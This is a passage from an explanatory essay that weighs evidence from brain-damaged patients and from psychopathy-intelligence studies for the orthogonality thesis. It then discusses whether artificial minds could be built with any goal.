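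The patients' IQ scores ranged from 84 to 143 and averaged about 106. Five of the six did well on the card-sorting test that Elliot passed, though two had poor memories. A psychologist who did not know what the study was about used interviews and reports from the patients' families to rate their capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt in their personal lives. Five had severe impairments in all three.

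| Kind of situation | Number | Example | Patients compared with the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | No significant difference |
| Moral, impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference |
| Moral, personal, easy | 8 | Abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | No difference: all the patients refused |
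| Moral, personal, hard | 13 | Smothering your baby to save a number of people | Patients said yes more often |

In the hard personal cases, the patients' odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of people with other brain damage. If a healthy person said yes half the time, a patient would say yes about 82 per cent of the time. Because there were only six patients, the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. But the patients said yes more often than both other groups in all 13 cases.

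Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they knew, such as "save as many people as possible" and "don't harm others". These rules conflict only in the hard cases, where healthy people's horror at killing someone with their own hands often decides their answer. Patients who felt little horror would be freer to choose to save more lives.

People who approve of such killings might instead be reasoning more carefully. *Cold or calculating?* describes a dispute over whether this is true of healthy people. Defenders of utilitarianism say they are no colder than anyone else and simply think beyond their gut reactions. Brain damage is unlikely to have made Koenigs's patients better at reasoning, so reduced aversion is the more likely explanation for them. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists other groups with shallow emotions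 who make similar choices, including people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. It also cites a study in which patients with vmPFC damage showed a weaker skin response than usual to personal dilemmas.

Other patients make the opposite choices. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory. These patients refused more often than healthy people to harm one person to save several, and their skin responses showed stronger emotional arousal. Together, the results from the two groups of patients suggest that people with stronger emotional reactions are more likely to refuse. However, the judgement might cause the arousal rather than result from it, and hippocampal damage could also affect how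 people imagine a dilemma.

Damage to the vmPFC seems to have weakened the patients' concern for others while leaving their anger poorly controlled. Koenigs and colleagues mention another experiment in which such patients rejected unfair offers of money more often than healthy people did, apparently out of anger. Someone who cared only about the result would have taken the money, so the patients were not coldly calculating in general.

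Damasio, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Feeling Right from Wrong* that people can judge moral dilemmas by reason alone, by emotion alone, or by a mixture of the two. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger versions of his theory, which hold that nobody can decide without emotion. But judging an imaginary case may well differ from making a real decision. According to IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, Damasio and his colleagues warned that the results could not predict how people would act in real situations.

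The study supports the orthogonality thesis only a little. It suggests that a change in emotion can alter how people weigh one end against another, even when their intellect is mostly intact, but the patients did not acquire strange new ends. They wanted to save lives, as healthy people do, and refused to abandon a baby for convenience.

### Are psychopaths clever?

People with psychopathic traits provide a larger test. They tend to be callous, remorseless, manipulative and impulsive, and many care very little about others. If intelligence required concern for other people, they should do badly on intelligence tests. But Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal description of psychopathy in 1941, described the psychopath as usually cleverer than the average person, according to *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*.

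Neither expectation fits the evidence. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined many studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Someone whose psychopathy was one standard deviation above average would therefore be expected to score about one IQ point below average. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly, and found that none of these traits had a meaningful relation to intelligence. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, according to Clearer Thinking.

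Different parts of psychopathy can relate differently to intelligence, which a total score can hide. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the interpersonal part, which includes charm and manipulation, was associated with slightly higher intelligence, while the affective part, which includes lack of empathy and remorse, was associated with lower intelligence. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* also found a weak negative correlation for the affective part alone. So people who care less about others may be slightly less intelligent on average. But the relation is far too weak to suggest that intelligence requires concern for others, and something else that affects both, such as a difficult childhood, could explain it.

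An IQ score is also a poor measure of practical intelligence, as Elliot showed. Some psychopaths lead chaotic lives, and the standard checklist for psychopathy includes a lack of long-term goals. *Psychopathy and Decision-Making* comes closer to measuring practical intelligence. Offenders played a gambling game with dice and took tests of psychopathy and reasoning. Those with more antisocial traits made riskier choices, with a correlation of −0.35 between the traits and good play. Neither callousness nor a low score on the reasoning test was associated with worse play. In this small study, people who cared little about others could still gamble sensibly, but a dice game is much easier than managing a life.

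### From people to all possible minds

These studies are evidence against claims that intelligence needs one particular kind of emotion. A few intelligent people who lack guilt or empathy are enough to disprove the claim that nobody can reason well without them. Armstrong similarly points out that scientists have ranged from humanitarians to murderers, and that people's motives include those of saints, torturers and foot fetishists. He argues that if we can build AI at all, we could probably build it with any goal that some person has had.

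But variation among people can't show that *every* goal is possible. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different to us but whose brains were almost identical compared with the whole range of possible minds. People vary within a small part of that range, so a goal that no person has ever had may be impossible for reasons that studies of people would never reveal.

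We also can't infer from a weak correlation among people that a trait is unnecessary. Heart size may not predict intelligence among healthy adults, but everyone needs a heart to think. Psychopaths lack much of the ordinary concern for others, but they still feel hunger, boredom and anger, and many seek excitement. Koenigs's patients also still felt anger. If intelligence required *some* drive that everyone has, comparing people's IQ scores would not reveal it.

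Machines can differ from each other far more than people do. The card-playing program with its reward reversed showed, on a small scale, one learning method serving opposite goals. A more demanding test would train large models from scratch, with the same design and amount of practice, towards goals as different as curing patients and making paperclips. If some goals consistently produced less capable models, researchers could ask whether the missing ability depended on a drive that those goals did not provide.
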